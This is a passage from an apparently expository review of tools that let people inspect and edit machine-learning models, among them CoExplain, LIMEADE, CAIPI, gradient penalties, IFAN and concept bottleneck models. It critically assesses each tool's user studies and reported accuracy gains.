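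*The Squealer* (2026) is closer to GAM Changer. The user clicks on a graph to add an imaginary data point, and the curve bends towards it at once. A slider controls how strongly the point pulls. The program then makes a noise whose pitch depends on how much worse the new curve fits the real data. Unlike accuracy, the pitch responds to small changes, because it doesn't depend on any case crossing a threshold. The asthma edit would still register as a worse fit, though, for the same reason that the Rashomon set would exclude it.

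All these tools rely on someone noticing that a curve is wrong, and a model may have dozens of curves. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, a language model, to look for such errors. Their software converted each curve into a list of bins and scores, and GPT-4 read the lists one by one, pointed out surprising patterns and proposed corrections.

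One of GPT-4's answers about the pneumonia data shows how easily a reader can misinterpret a curve. Asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, GPT-4 found the correct height on the curve, 0.29, and converted it to a probability of 57.2%. Lengerich and colleagues accept this answer, but 0.29 is only the age term. About 11% of the patients died, so an 82-year-old who was average in every other respect would have a risk of roughly 14%.

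Language models have since become much better at finding errors. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model examined 24 medical models into which the researchers had inserted a flaw. Using only the models' predictions, it found the flaw in 96% of the runs. A script written for the purpose also found nearly all the flaws. The language model was less reliable on relationships that nobody had planted. Only about one in nine of the unexpected relationships it proposed also held in later patients, twice the rate for pairs of features picked at random.

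## Can people rewrite the rules that explain a neural network?

A neural network has no bars or curves for a person to adjust, so Chen and colleagues' system, CoExplain, shows people a decision tree that imitates the network. When someone rewrites the tree, CoExplain builds a new network to match the edited tree.

A small decision tree is easy to put into words. One for heart disease might predict high risk for anyone aged 60 or over, high risk for anyone younger with a resting blood pressure of at least 150, and low risk for everyone else.

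### Earlier rule editors

People were discussing how to edit a learned tree more than thirty years ago. *Query by Browsing* (Dix and Patrick, 1994) describes a database program in which the user marks some of the records she wants and some she doesn't. The program learns a decision tree from these marks, displays it as a database query and highlights every record it selects.

The user needs to see the query because her ticks may fit several rules. In the paper's bank example, she ticks two customers who are over their overdraft limits and at least £100 overdrawn. They are also the only two with the title "Mr", so the simplest tree selects customers by title rather than by debt. In *Query-by-Browsing*, Dix recalls proposing the program in the early 1990s partly to warn that hidden rules of this kind could discriminate by sex or ethnicity.

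Dix and Patrick also wanted people to be able to edit the query. Someone who sees "salary over £1,500" but means £1,550 could change the number instead of looking for examples that would make the program change it. The program would then have to mark that part of the tree as fixed so that later learning didn't overwrite it. They ruled out neural networks as the main method because they thought it "virtually impossible" to get a readable query from one.

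In the current version, people can tell the program to ignore a column, or mark a single cell as unimportant. The program never uses an ignored column, but Dix (2025) warns in *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations* that it can't always follow preferences about cells.

*Editable Machine Learning Models?* (Vojíř and Kliegr, 2020) presents an editor for lists of rules. The first rule that fits a case determines its class, so deleting or moving one rule can change which later rules apply. In early online trials, people mostly deleted rules, which took the least effort, until the researchers asked them to make several edits of each kind. Judging from the logs, people seemed to have trouble connecting their edits to changes in accuracy, and the editor had no easy way to undo the last edit.

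In both programs the rules are the model itself, which isn't true of a neural network.

### Applying edited rules without changing the model

*User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that changes a model's input instead of the model itself. Suppose a lender's model approves loans for people who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree, and the lender lowers the age limit to 26. An applicant aged 28 satisfies the new rule but not the old one, so the program changes her age to 31 and runs the model again. If the model approves the loan, she gets it. If the model still rejects her, the reason is probably something other than her age, and the rejection stands.

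Daly and colleagues call this a soft constraint. With a hard constraint, the program gives the edited rule's answer whatever the model predicts. This is safer when the rule is a legal requirement. Either way, the program works like a what-if tool that runs automatically on every later case.

The researchers tested both versions on four standard datasets, with a simulated user supplying corrections. Soft constraints usually improved accuracy between retrainings, and in most cases did better than hard ones. But when the model had learned from only 2% of the data, the soft version did poorly because it still relied on that weak model. The hard version soon beat a model repeatedly retrained on new labels. However, the simulated user's rules came from the whole dataset, including the examples held back for testing, so the reported gains are probably inflated.

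*RuleEdit* (Lee and Teo) also leaves the network unchanged, but averages its probabilities with those of a few editable rules. Lee and Teo tested it with 21 health professionals and students who were assessing stroke patients' movements. Letting them preview how an edit would affect similar cases raised the average improvement in performance on the patient being assessed from 11.50% to 36.38%. However, performance could get worse when the researchers pooled the edits and applied them to all patients.

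*AIMEE* (2022) describes another option, a tool that alters the training data to fit the edited rules and then retrains the model. In two later studies with 23 participants in total, Piorkowski, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2023) found that people interpreted the tool's rules correctly.

### From a network to a tree

CoExplain changes the network by letting people edit a decision tree that imitates it. The tree is made by *distillation*, training a simple model to imitate a complicated one. The program runs cases through the network, records the predictions, and trains the tree to reproduce them, even the wrong ones. If the network underestimates the risk for some group of patients, a tree that imitates it well will too, and the person reading the tree may notice.

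*Fidelity* is the share of cases in which the tree and the network make the same prediction. In the study by Chen and colleagues, it averaged 97.5% for an income task, 96.8% for house prices and 96.5% for heart disease. The two disagreed in about three cases out of a hundred, so in those cases the tree explained a prediction the network hadn't made.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee that the tree and the network use the same features. Large houses tend to have more bathrooms, so a tree could test the number of bathrooms while the network relied mainly on floor area. Someone who edited the bathroom rule would be correcting the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues checked whether people's edits turned out worse when fidelity was lower and found almost no relationship, but fidelity was high throughout. The one exception was that accuracy on house prices fell as fidelity rose. They suspect that the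 more faithful trees were larger and that people put less effort into editing them.

### From a tree back to a network

When a person edits the tree, CoExplain converts it into a network with a matching structure. The heart disease tree has two tests, age and blood pressure, and the conversion works as follows:

1. The first layer has two neurons for each test, one for "yes" and one for "no". Each is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
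2. The second layer has one neuron for each path through the tree. Where a path depends on two answers, a and b, the neuron calculates max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1.
3. The output layer has one neuron for each class. It adds up the paths that lead to that class, with a maximum of 1.

Chen and colleagues write that this can "exactly convert" a tree into a network, which is true as long as every first-layer neuron is exactly 0 or 1. But training changes the network's numbers in small steps, following the direction that reduces the error. If a neuron jumps from 0 to 1, a small change in its threshold usually has no effect, so there is no direction to follow. CoExplain therefore replaces the jump with a *sigmoid*, the smooth curve 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is how far the feature is above its threshold.

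Networks usually work with rescaled features. Suppose one unit is 10 years of age or 20 points of blood pressure. A patient aged 56 with a blood pressure of 142 is then 0.4 units below each threshold, and the sigmoid gives 0.40 for "yes" and 0.60 for "no" on both tests.

| Neuron | With exact steps | With sigmoids |
|---|---|---|
| Age is 60 or over | 0 | 0.40 |
| Age is under 60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Blood pressure is 150 or over | 0 | 0.40 |
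| Blood pressure is under 150 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Path 1: 60 or over | 0 | 0.40 |
| Path 2: under 60, and 150 or over | 0 | 0.00 |
| Path 3: under 60, and under 150 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Output for high risk (paths 1 and 2) | 0 | 0.40 |
| Output for low risk (path 3) | 1 | 0.20 |

The tree and the network with exact steps both classify this patient as low risk. With sigmoids, the network's output for high risk is larger, so its prediction contradicts the rule the person has just written.

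A little algebra shows when this happens. If p is the sigmoid for the age test and q the one for blood pressure, the outputs simplify to

high = max(p, q)

low = max(0, 1 − p − q)

A patient who meets either threshold has a p or q of at least 0.5, so the network correctly predicts high risk. The errors all affect patients who are below both thresholds but close to at least one, whom the network wrongly puts at high risk. For someone equally far below both thresholds, the error occurs within 0.69 units of them, or about 7 years and 14 points. A patient very close to one threshold can still be misclassified when far below the other. For example, at age 58 with a blood pressure of 110, the outputs are 0.45 for high risk and 0.43 for low risk.

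Steeper sigmoids would reduce the problem. If the program multiplied z by 10, the errors would affect only patients less than a year below the age threshold or within about 1.4 points of the blood pressure threshold. But the curve would be almost flat for most patients, so someone ten years below the age threshold would have hardly any influence on where training moved that threshold.

Chen and colleagues don't report how often a converted network differs from the tree a person wrote. They measure fidelity by comparing each network with a tree distilled from it, and that tree can differ from the person's.

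### Asking the program to improve the rules

A person using CoExplain can ask for two kinds of help. The milder kind retrains the network on the data but changes only the numbers that represent the tree's thresholds, so the tree keeps its shape. People can also lock a threshold they are sure of, much as Dix and Patrick suggested in 1994.

The other kind lets the program change the structure. The program can adjust all the network's numbers, including those of spare neurons, which start at zero and leave room for new tests. It then distils a new tree from the adjusted network and shows it next to the person's own, with a list of the changes. The person can accept all or some of them.

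To keep the new tree close to hers, training minimises a total of three terms:

total = prediction error on the data + λ₁ × difference from her tree's predictions + λ₂ × structure term

Two sliders, for prediction similarity and structure similarity, set λ₁ and λ₂. The structure term uses *tree edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into the other. The program can't use this distance directly to adjust the network, because it changes only in whole steps and is calculated from the distilled tree. Instead, a second model learns to estimate the distance from the network's numbers.

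The paper's formula doesn't in itself keep the new tree close to the person's. Its structure term is the squared difference between the estimated distance and the true one, so minimising it makes the estimate accurate. To keep the trees close, the formula would also need to penalise the estimated distance. The software may do this, but the paper doesn't say so.

### How well did people predict the AI?

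Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain with 43 students aged 19 to 30, from 18 fields of study. Fifteen could read the network's tree but not change it, 14 wrote and edited a tree by hand, and 14 used CoExplain and could ask for improvements. In three tasks, everyone judged whether a person's income, the price of a house and a patient's risk of heart disease were high or low, using four or five features.

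In each task, participants went through 20 cases. For each one, they guessed what the AI would predict, guessed again with its rules on the screen, and then saw its prediction and the correct answer. The two editing groups could revise their rules as they went along.

| Correct guesses about the AI | Read-only | Manual editing | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, rules hidden | 66.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
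| Income, rules shown | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House price, rules hidden | 61.6% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| House price, rules shown | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease, rules hidden | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Heart disease, rules shown | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

Both editing groups did significantly better than the read-only group, with no significant difference between the two. The researchers attribute this to the *generation effect*, the finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it."

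That may be right, but the groups were predicting different models. The editing groups predicted a model based on their own rules, while the read-only group had to learn rules it had not written. To separate the benefit of editing from the benefit of agreeable rules, the study would have needed another group to read trees that other participants had written.

The read-only group's result for house prices supports this concern. Participants guessed correctly only 61.9% of the time, although following the tree they were shown would have matched the network in about 97% of cases. Some may have misread the tree, but others probably didn't believe it. One complained that more bedrooms led to a low price "when logically it should be high".

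The evidence that CoExplain saves effort is clearer, because both editing groups had the same job.

| Average per task | Manual editing | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Rounds of editing | 3.62 | 1.59 |
| Editing time | 7.18 minutes | 3.36 minutes |

The first version of one participant's income rules was 66.0% accurate on the training data, and the program raised this to 71.8% with four edits. The participant accepted the edits and made further changes, which lowered accuracy to 68.6%. The program then raised it to 71.9%, and after one more round the final tree reached 73.8%.

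People accepted about 90% of the program's edits. A pharmacy student accepted its threshold for maximum heart rate because the numbers were unfamiliar. Others deferred more readily, including one who said the program "kept rejecting" age as a feature, "so maybe I should just follow the AI and see". But another participant objected when it dropped bedrooms and bathrooms from the house-price rules. A shorter editing time is therefore not always a good sign, because people also save time when they accept changes without checking them.

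### Which data should the rules fit?

The researchers deliberately gave the network and the participants different information. They split the income and heart disease records by sex, and the housing records by whether the house was more than 50 years old. They trained the network on one part of each dataset and derived a "guideline rule" from the other. This rule was a small decision tree that every participant received as background knowledge. The researchers then tested the final models on both kinds of data.

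| Average result | Read-only | Manual editing | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits separating the tree from the guideline rule | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |

Compared with the unedited network, manual editing lowered performance by 19.1 percentage points on the original data and raised it by 21.9 on the guideline data. CoExplain lowered it by only 9.0 points and raised it by 26.2. Chen and colleagues call CoExplain's performance "near-optimal", which is generous given the nine-point drop on the original data. The gains on the guideline data are also uncertain, because they varied a lot between tasks and the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant.

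Which model is best depends on where people will use it. If future cases are a mixture of the two kinds, these averages imply that CoExplain's model beats the unedited one once about 26% of cases resemble the guideline data. For a manually edited model, the threshold is about 47%. If nearly all the hospital's patients are like those in the original records, the unedited network is the best choice.

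The paper is unclear about which situation it represents. It uses accuracy on the guideline data to measure how well the AI matches what the user wants. But it also compares the guideline to partial, textbook knowledge and describes the original data as representing the real world. If that description is right, the edits made the classifier worse in real use.

The study also can't show that people contributed their own knowledge. The researchers gave participants the guideline rule as a starting point, and the manually edited trees were only about three edits away from it. Much of the gain on the guideline data probably came from copying that rule into the model. The experiment does show that people without programming skills can put a rule they've been given into a network, which is useful when a hospital or lender adopts a new policy. The researchers recommend studying whether experts would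 write good rules from experience.

Starting with the machine's rules might also help. Yang, Kandogan and colleagues (2019), in *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning*, asked experts to refine learned rules for classifying text. They found that providing rules improved productivity and reduced both the number of people and the expertise needed.

### Is editing faster than labelling?

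Chen and colleagues also estimated how many labels it would take to match what users achieved by editing. On the heart disease task, which has 460 cases, they retrained the original network on growing numbers of labels from the guideline data. It matched the average CoExplain user after 148 labels, about 32% of the cases. At 6.6 seconds per label, that would take 16.3 minutes, compared with 3.36 minutes of editing. The retrained network continued to improve with more labels.

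The labels came from the guideline tree rather than from people, and the labelling time of 6.6 seconds came from a 2009 paper by Arora, Nyberg and Rosé about annotating language data. A person would have to label each case in less than 1.4 seconds to tie with editing, so the exact speed hardly matters. Using real diagnoses would also favour editing, because they take far longer than six seconds and people make mistakes that the simulated labels didn't contain.

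Other assumptions unfairly favour CoExplain. The 3.36 minutes cover only the editing, not the time people spent learning the guideline rule and the interface. Labelling might also require fewer cases if a program chose the most informative ones.

The larger problem is that the labeller in this comparison starts with a rule but has to apply it by hand. Anyone who can write down the guideline tree can have a computer apply it to all 460 patients instantly. Labelling by hand makes sense for people who can recognise a case but can't state the rule, and they couldn't edit a tree in three minutes either. The result therefore doesn't settle how experts should spend their time, which Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2024) still described as an open question in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*.

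In the hockey experiment, labelling produced the better classifiers when the classifiers could use every word, but the participants had no good set of words to copy.

### Larger trees

Chen and colleagues limited the trees in their study to four levels and 16 endpoints, which kept the networks to about 150 neurons. A full tree with ten levels would need 20,460 neurons. A computer can easily handle that many, but the tree could have 1,024 endpoints, far too many for a person to check. Even short lists of rules take time to read. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) includes a study in which people used 20 rules extracted from a neural network to complete 12 tasks. They took almost 15 minutes on average, and slowed down when they had to compare several rules.

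One solution is to divide the model into parts that people can edit separately. Chen and colleagues took nine connected decision trees from a textbook on reading electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They converted each tree into a small network and trained the networks on a public collection of 21,837 recordings to recognise 21 diagnoses. The accuracy was 92.0% and the AUC was 0.836. A model that always answered "no" could also have high accuracy, because most patients have few of the 21 conditions. The study used the textbook rules in place of a person's edits, and no cardiologist tried to find or correct a mistake in the nine trees.

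## How does an edit reach a model that its explanation only approximates?

CoExplain builds a new network from the tree a person has edited. Most other methods keep the existing network and turn the edit into training material, such as extra examples or an extra penalty. Whether the person dragged a bar, highlighted a word or marked part of a picture, many different changes to the network could produce the edited explanation, and they don't all have the same effect on later predictions.

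### Why there is no single number to change

The bars often come from LIME, a program that can explain individual predictions of almost any classifier. To explain why a network put a message in the hockey folder, LIME makes many copies of the message with random words missing and runs them through the network. It then fits a weighted sum to the results and each word's weight becomes its bar, but the network itself doesn't use these weights.

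Suppose the word "canadian" in a message affects a network's hockey score through two neurons. The first adds 0.5 and the second subtracts 0.2, so the bar shows 0.3. A reader drags the bar to zero. The program could cut both connections, weaken the first until it adds only 0.2, or strengthen the second until it subtracts 0.5. All three changes give zero for this message. But in a message where only the first neuron is active, "canadian" would now add 0, 0.2 or 0.5, depending on the change made.

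The network may not even have an input for the word. Many networks work with *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that represent a whole text or image and that people can't interpret. *LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) therefore keeps the explanation's features separate from the model's and translates from one to the other.

The bars can also vary by chance, because LIME deletes words at random. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, ran LIME ten times for each prediction and kept the features that came up most often. Without a precaution like this, a person might correct a bar that would not appear if LIME ran again.

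### Turning advice into examples

LIMEADE leaves the model's numbers alone and adds to its training data. A person marks a feature in the explanation as evidence for or against a class, and the program then takes four steps:

1. It finds or creates examples that contain the feature.
2. It labels all of them according to the advice.
3. It gives more weight to examples that resemble the case the person was looking at.
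4. It adds them to the training data and retrains the model.

The third step limits how far the advice spreads. Someone who asks for more papers about "BERT" while reading about language processing means a language model, but in biology papers the word often refers to a gene.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on 20 image classifiers that each detected one kind of object. In their example, a skateboard detector wrongly reports a skateboard in a photo of a skier because of the helmet. A helmet is reasonable evidence of skateboarding, so the person leaves it alone and marks the skis and poles as evidence against. The program finds the 50 images with the most similar regions, labels them all "not skateboard" and retrains the detector. If one of those images does contain a skateboard, its new label is wrong.

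Each classifier started with only two labelled images and was right 66.8% of the time on average. Labelling two more images raised accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while advice about two images raised it by 9.3. Advice did better for 16 of the 20 objects, although the difference was statistically clear for only seven of them. When classifiers started with ten labelled images, advice no longer had an advantage, adding 0.6 points compared with 0.9 for labels.

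Even this small advantage may be overstated. The advice came from a computer, which used existing outlines of the objects. The researchers also chose the method's settings using 800 labelled images per object, which a person who had labelled only two wouldn't have. Each piece of advice brought in dozens of similar images, while the comparison method added just two, so some of the gain may have come from the extra images rather than from the advice.

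### Advice about research papers

The second test involved real users of Semantic Sanity, a website that recommends computer science papers. Under each paper, it shows four topics with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. When someone likes the topic "agents", the program averages the embeddings of the 100 papers in which the word is most prominent and adds the result to the user's history as another liked paper. This version doesn't give extra weight to similar cases, so advice about "BERT" would also apply in biology.

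In a study by Lee and colleagues, 21 people built a feed of papers on a subject they had chosen, once with topic ratings and once with ratings of whole papers only, taking up to ten minutes for each. All 21 felt more in control with topic ratings, and 17 trusted that version more. They then rated the top 20 recommendations from each feed without knowing which feed had produced them. The ratings did not differ significantly, and the averages slightly favoured the feed built without topic ratings. Only the version with topic ratings showed explanations, so people may have liked seeing the reasons as much as being able to change them.

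The researchers also used records from 30 feeds on the public site to simulate how well topic ratings would work. With two rated papers, the score was 0.884 on a ranking measure from 0 to 1. Adding the user's topic ratings, 4.4 on average, raised it to 0.899, about the same as five rated papers without topics (0.901), so rating a topic helped roughly as much as rating a paper. The simulation assumed that users had already rated all their topics, including topics from papers they wouldn't yet have seen.

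Four of the 21 participants thought topic ratings were too powerful, and the researchers later weakened them. A bar shows how important a feature is now, but the number and weight of extra examples needed to move the bar to a given height are not known in advance.

Advice can also limit what a user can give advice on next. If she likes "fairness", papers about fairness rise in the feed, and "fairness" then appears in most of the explanations in place of topics she hasn't rated. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing topics partly at random, with chances proportional to the fourth power of their importance. If three topics have importances of 3, 2 and 1, their chances of being picked first are about 83%, 16% and 1%. This makes the explanation a little less accurate, because it sometimes leaves out an important topic to make room for one the user can act on.

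### Copies that break a false link

LIMEADE can tie a feature to a class, but people often want to remove a link. Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, is designed for predictions that are right for the wrong reasons. The program shows an example with its prediction and a LIME explanation, and the person marks any features that shouldn't have counted. For each marked feature, the program makes several copies of the example, changing that feature's value and keeping everything else the same, including the label. It then retrains on the enlarged data. If the prediction is wrong, CAIPI asks only for the right label.

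The word "Tuesday" happened to occur in three of the five hockey messages and none of the five baseball messages. If a person marks it as irrelevant in all three and the program makes three copies of each without the word, the hockey folder grows to 14 messages, and the share that mention Tuesday falls from 60% to 21%. This weakens the link between the word and hockey but doesn't remove it, because there is still no baseball message with the word. The copies also make every other word in those three messages count four times. Hockey now makes up 14 of the 19 messages, so a classifier that takes folder size into account will lean towards hockey.

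The method works better when the corrections cover every class. Teso and Kersting added a small grey patch to a corner of each image in a public collection of clothing images. The shade of the patch indicated the type of clothing in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained on these images classified only 48% of the test images correctly. Adding one copy of each training image, with the patch in a random shade, raised accuracy to 82%, and adding more copies raised it above 85%. Again, a computer supplied the corrections, marking the patch perfectly in every image. The study's only human participants, 17 students, answered a questionnaire about explanations and made no corrections.

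Another test used tiny coloured images that each satisfied both of two rules or neither: the four corners had the same colour, and three pixels at the top all had different colours. Labels therefore couldn't show which rule was meant. Using the copies to point to one rule had little effect on a classifier that tends to spread its weights over many features, but clearly changed a similar classifier that sets most weights to zero. A correct edit can therefore fail because of the type of model behind the explanation, and an ordinary user has no way of knowing which type it is.

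### Penalising the wrong reasons

Instead of adding examples, a program can change what training tries to minimise. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the *gradient*, which measures how much the model's output changes when one input changes slightly. A person marks inputs that should be irrelevant, and training penalises large gradients there:

loss = −Σ y(n,k) log ŷ(n,k) + λ₁ Σ [A(n,d) × ∂/∂x(n,d) Σₖ log ŷ(n,k)]² + λ₂ Σ θ(i)²

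The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where y(n,k) is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ(n,k) is the predicted probability. In the second term, A(n,d) is 1 if the person has marked feature d as irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, small. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the second and third terms.

With two classes, the gradient in the second term is g × (1 − 2p), where p is the probability of one class and g is how fast the log odds change with the feature. Suppose the feature is the brightness of a grey patch, g is 2 and p is 90%. The gradient is then −1.6, and the penalty is λ₁ times its square, or 2.56λ₁. If training reduces g to 0.5 and p stays the same, the penalty falls to a sixteenth of its previous value. But when p is 50%, the penalty is zero however large g is, so the cases where the prediction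 is least certain don't help reduce the network's reliance on the patch.

With this method, a person could shorten an editable bar but not lengthen it. Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients for relevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also chose a penalty over a strict ban, since people may mark features imprecisely. The network can therefore keep using a marked feature if doing so lowers the first term enough to outweigh the penalty.

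λ₁ is also hard to set. The usual approach is to try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data, but if those data contain the same misleading patch, the best value will be one that lets the network use the patch. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. If λ₁ is far too high, the network ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

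They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with grey patches like those in the clothing images. Without the penalty, the network was 99.6% accurate on the training images and 55% on the test images. With it, and with the patches marked in every training image, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for ordinary digits. Marking every image would be tedious, but it may not be necessary. On the small coloured images that Teso and Kersting later reused, marking about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, was enough to switch the network from the corner rule to the other one. Fifty were enough when every training batch included some of them.

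If nobody knows which features are misleading, the program can mark them. It trains one network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, then trains a second network that has to rely on other inputs, and repeats the process. A person then chooses among the networks, as she might choose among equally accurate additive models. The second network trained on the digits already matched the accuracy for ordinary digits.

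Lee and colleagues object that tests like these use an artificial flaw that one simple tip can fix. Real errors are rarely as localized as a grey square in the corner. *Right for Better Reasons* also points out a technical weakness, which is that gradients only approximate the boundary between a model's decisions.

### When the bar moves more than the model

A network can satisfy a penalty on its explanation without changing its behaviour as much as the explanation suggests. To test this, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (*Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three misleading clues: a coloured patch, a typical background for each type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. They then used the exact outline of the clothing to correct the networks in different ways.

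Some of the methods penalised explanations that highlighted anything outside the outline, or rewarded those that matched it. These methods improved the explanations most, putting up to 14 percentage points more of the highlighting on the clothing, but they raised accuracy on test images where the clue was random by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on extra images that showed only the clothing raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This training worked best for patches and backgrounds, which the program could cut out, and less well for the tint, which also covered the clothing. None of the methods helped noticeably when there was no misleading clue. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each correction by its accuracy on the test images.

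These results favour methods that change the training examples, as CAIPI does, over methods that train the explanation. They also show that the bar can mislead someone judging an edit. A person who marks the patch as irrelevant, and finds after retraining that it hardly appears in the new explanation, would naturally conclude that the edit had worked, though the network might still be using the patch. In the study, the improvement was largest in explanations of the same family as the one used in training, and smaller in others, such as LIME. An interface could therefore check an edit with a different kind of explanation.

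A better check is to change the feature and see whether the predictions change. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) does this with a network that had learned to rely on a meaningless marker in photographs. Adding the marker to 9,000 test images changed 33.5% of the predictions. After a short round of training on counterexamples, adding it changed about 10%, and accuracy on cars, the worst-affected class, had risen from 48.3% to 80.5%. In a network that had never learned to use the marker, adding it changed 1.2% of the predictions, so the correction had removed most of the first network's reliance on the marker but not all of it.

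### Corrections in a separate layer

Retraining a whole network for one edit can damage things the network already does well. *IFAN* (Mosca, Dementieva and colleagues, 2023) describes a web tool for text classifiers that tries to limit the damage with *adapters*, small extra layers inserted between the existing ones. LIME highlights the words behind a prediction, the user changes the highlighting, and the program trains the adapters on the highlighted phrases while the rest of the network stays fixed. Switching the adapters off restores the original network, but it also removes every other correction they contain.

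The researchers used IFAN to correct a hate-speech classifier that made mistakes on messages about Jewish people. Three annotators edited the explanations for 24 of these mistakes and produced 40 phrases, which the researchers repeated to make 120 training examples. When they trained the classifier only on phrases from the mistakes it had been most confident about, its F1 score on hate speech in general fell from 0.79 to 0.31. Freezing the original network did not prevent this drop, because everything the network computed now passed through the adapters.

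Mixing the phrases with 500 of the original training messages brought F1 back to 0.79. Precision on messages about Jewish people was 0.97, up from 0.95 before any edits. Mosca and colleagues present this as successful debiasing, but the evidence is weak. They didn't train adapters on the 500 original messages alone, so the small gain may not come from the edits. In 16 of the 24 mistakes, the classifier had missed a hateful message. Precision doesn't count missed messages, so it can't show whether the edits fixed the more common kind of mistake.

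### Editing the reasons for a diagnosis

Rhino-Cyt is software for specialists who diagnose allergies and inflammation from cells in the lining of the nose. Its neural network sorts the cells in a microscope image into nine types. *Explanation-Driven Interventions for Artificial Intelligence Model Customization* (Esposito, Calvano and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that gives a written explanation for each classification, which the specialist can edit. For example, she might change a cell's colour from red to purple if she thinks the program got it wrong.

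How an edit takes effect depends on the model. If the explanation comes from a decision tree, the program can change the matching part of the tree immediately. With a neural network, the program stores the edit and later turns it into extra training data. The paper describes the result inconsistently, as "direct, real-time adaptation" in one place and "indirect, adaptive refinements over time" in another. It also doesn't specify how to retrain the model, so nobody can yet work out what a given edit would do.

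The paper reports no user evaluation, and leaves the effect of edits on accuracy and the handling of users' mistakes to future work. Desolda's *A Human–AI interaction paradigm and its application to rhinocytology* reports that specialists tested an earlier version. But the researchers had prepared that version's classifications in advance, so the test couldn't show whether edits improved later classifications. *Explanation-Driven Visual Interventions in Genomics*, a 2026 follow-up by Esposito, Buono and Lanzilotti, applies the same idea to identifying bacteria from DNA. It proposes a system and includes a prototype of the screen, but doesn't test whether doctors' corrections would help.

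### The wait between edit and effect

An edit that works through retraining takes effect only when the training finishes. The wait depends largely on how much of the model the program retrains. Semantic Sanity keeps its embeddings fixed and retrains only a simple classifier on top. IFAN trains only the adapters, but when nine people tried it, waiting time was still among the complaints. A gradient penalty applies throughout the network's training, so a new mark requires another round of training.

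| Method | When an edit acts | Why it may have little effect | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMEADE | After retraining on added examples | Other examples outweigh the advice | Predictions for anything similar to the added examples |
| CAIPI | After retraining on altered copies | The type of model doesn't respond to the copies | The balance of classes and the influence of other features |
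| Gradient penalty | After training with the new penalty | The feature still helps the network fit the labels | Which other features the network relies on |
| IFAN | After the adapters are trained | The original messages in the mix outweigh the phrases | Predictions for unrelated messages |
| Rhino-Cyt | At once for a decision tree, after retraining for a neural network | Unknown for a neural network | Unknown |

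Generating the new explanation can also take time. In tests by Ross and colleagues on a laptop, LIME needed 2.59 seconds to explain one newsgroup message, while computing a gradient took about half a millisecond. At LIME's speed, explaining a page of 20 recommendations would take nearly a minute. Lee and colleagues found LIME too slow for Semantic Sanity and replaced it with a single approximation of the whole recommender, which they could use for every paper.

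These delays make it hard to follow the principles behind EluciDebug, whose users saw the effect of each correction immediately and could undo it. With LIMEADE or CAIPI, a program could undo an edit by deleting the added examples, but it would then have to retrain the model. Teso and colleagues conclude that no general method yet satisfies all the principles.

A temporary correction can shorten the wait. The rule-based method that Daly and colleagues tested adjusts the next case without changing the model, so it could apply a person's edit until the retrained model is ready. The program could then compare the retrained model with the rule-based correction on held-out cases before dropping the rule. Other methods avoid retraining by changing a network's internal concepts while it runs.

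## Can people change the concepts a neural network uses while it runs?

People can change a network's concepts while it runs if one of its layers contains numbers that stand for things they recognise. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) builds such a layer into the network. The model first predicts named concepts from a knee x-ray, such as a bone spur or a narrowed joint, and then uses only those concepts to predict how severe the arthritis is. A radiologist who sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image can set that concept to zero, and the prediction changes at once, without retraining.

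### Correcting a bone spur

Suppose the second stage uses just two concepts, each scored from 0 to 1, and calculates the log odds of severe arthritis:

score = −3 + 4 × narrowed joint + 3 × bone spur

For one x-ray, the first stage gives 0.2 for a narrowed joint and 0.9 for a bone spur. The score is 0.5, so the probability of severe arthritis is 62.2%. When the radiologist changes the bone spur value to 0, the score falls to −2.2 and the probability falls to 10.0%.

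The second stage is readable in this example, and the sum that produces the prediction uses her correction directly. The first stage is still an opaque network, and nothing on the screen shows why it gave the spur a value of 0.9.

Koh and colleagues trained models with ten concepts on 36,369 data points from a study of knee x-rays, and models with 112 concepts, such as wing colour, on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Someone had to label all these concepts in the training data. On the x-rays, the best concept models were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. On the birds, the best concept model misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

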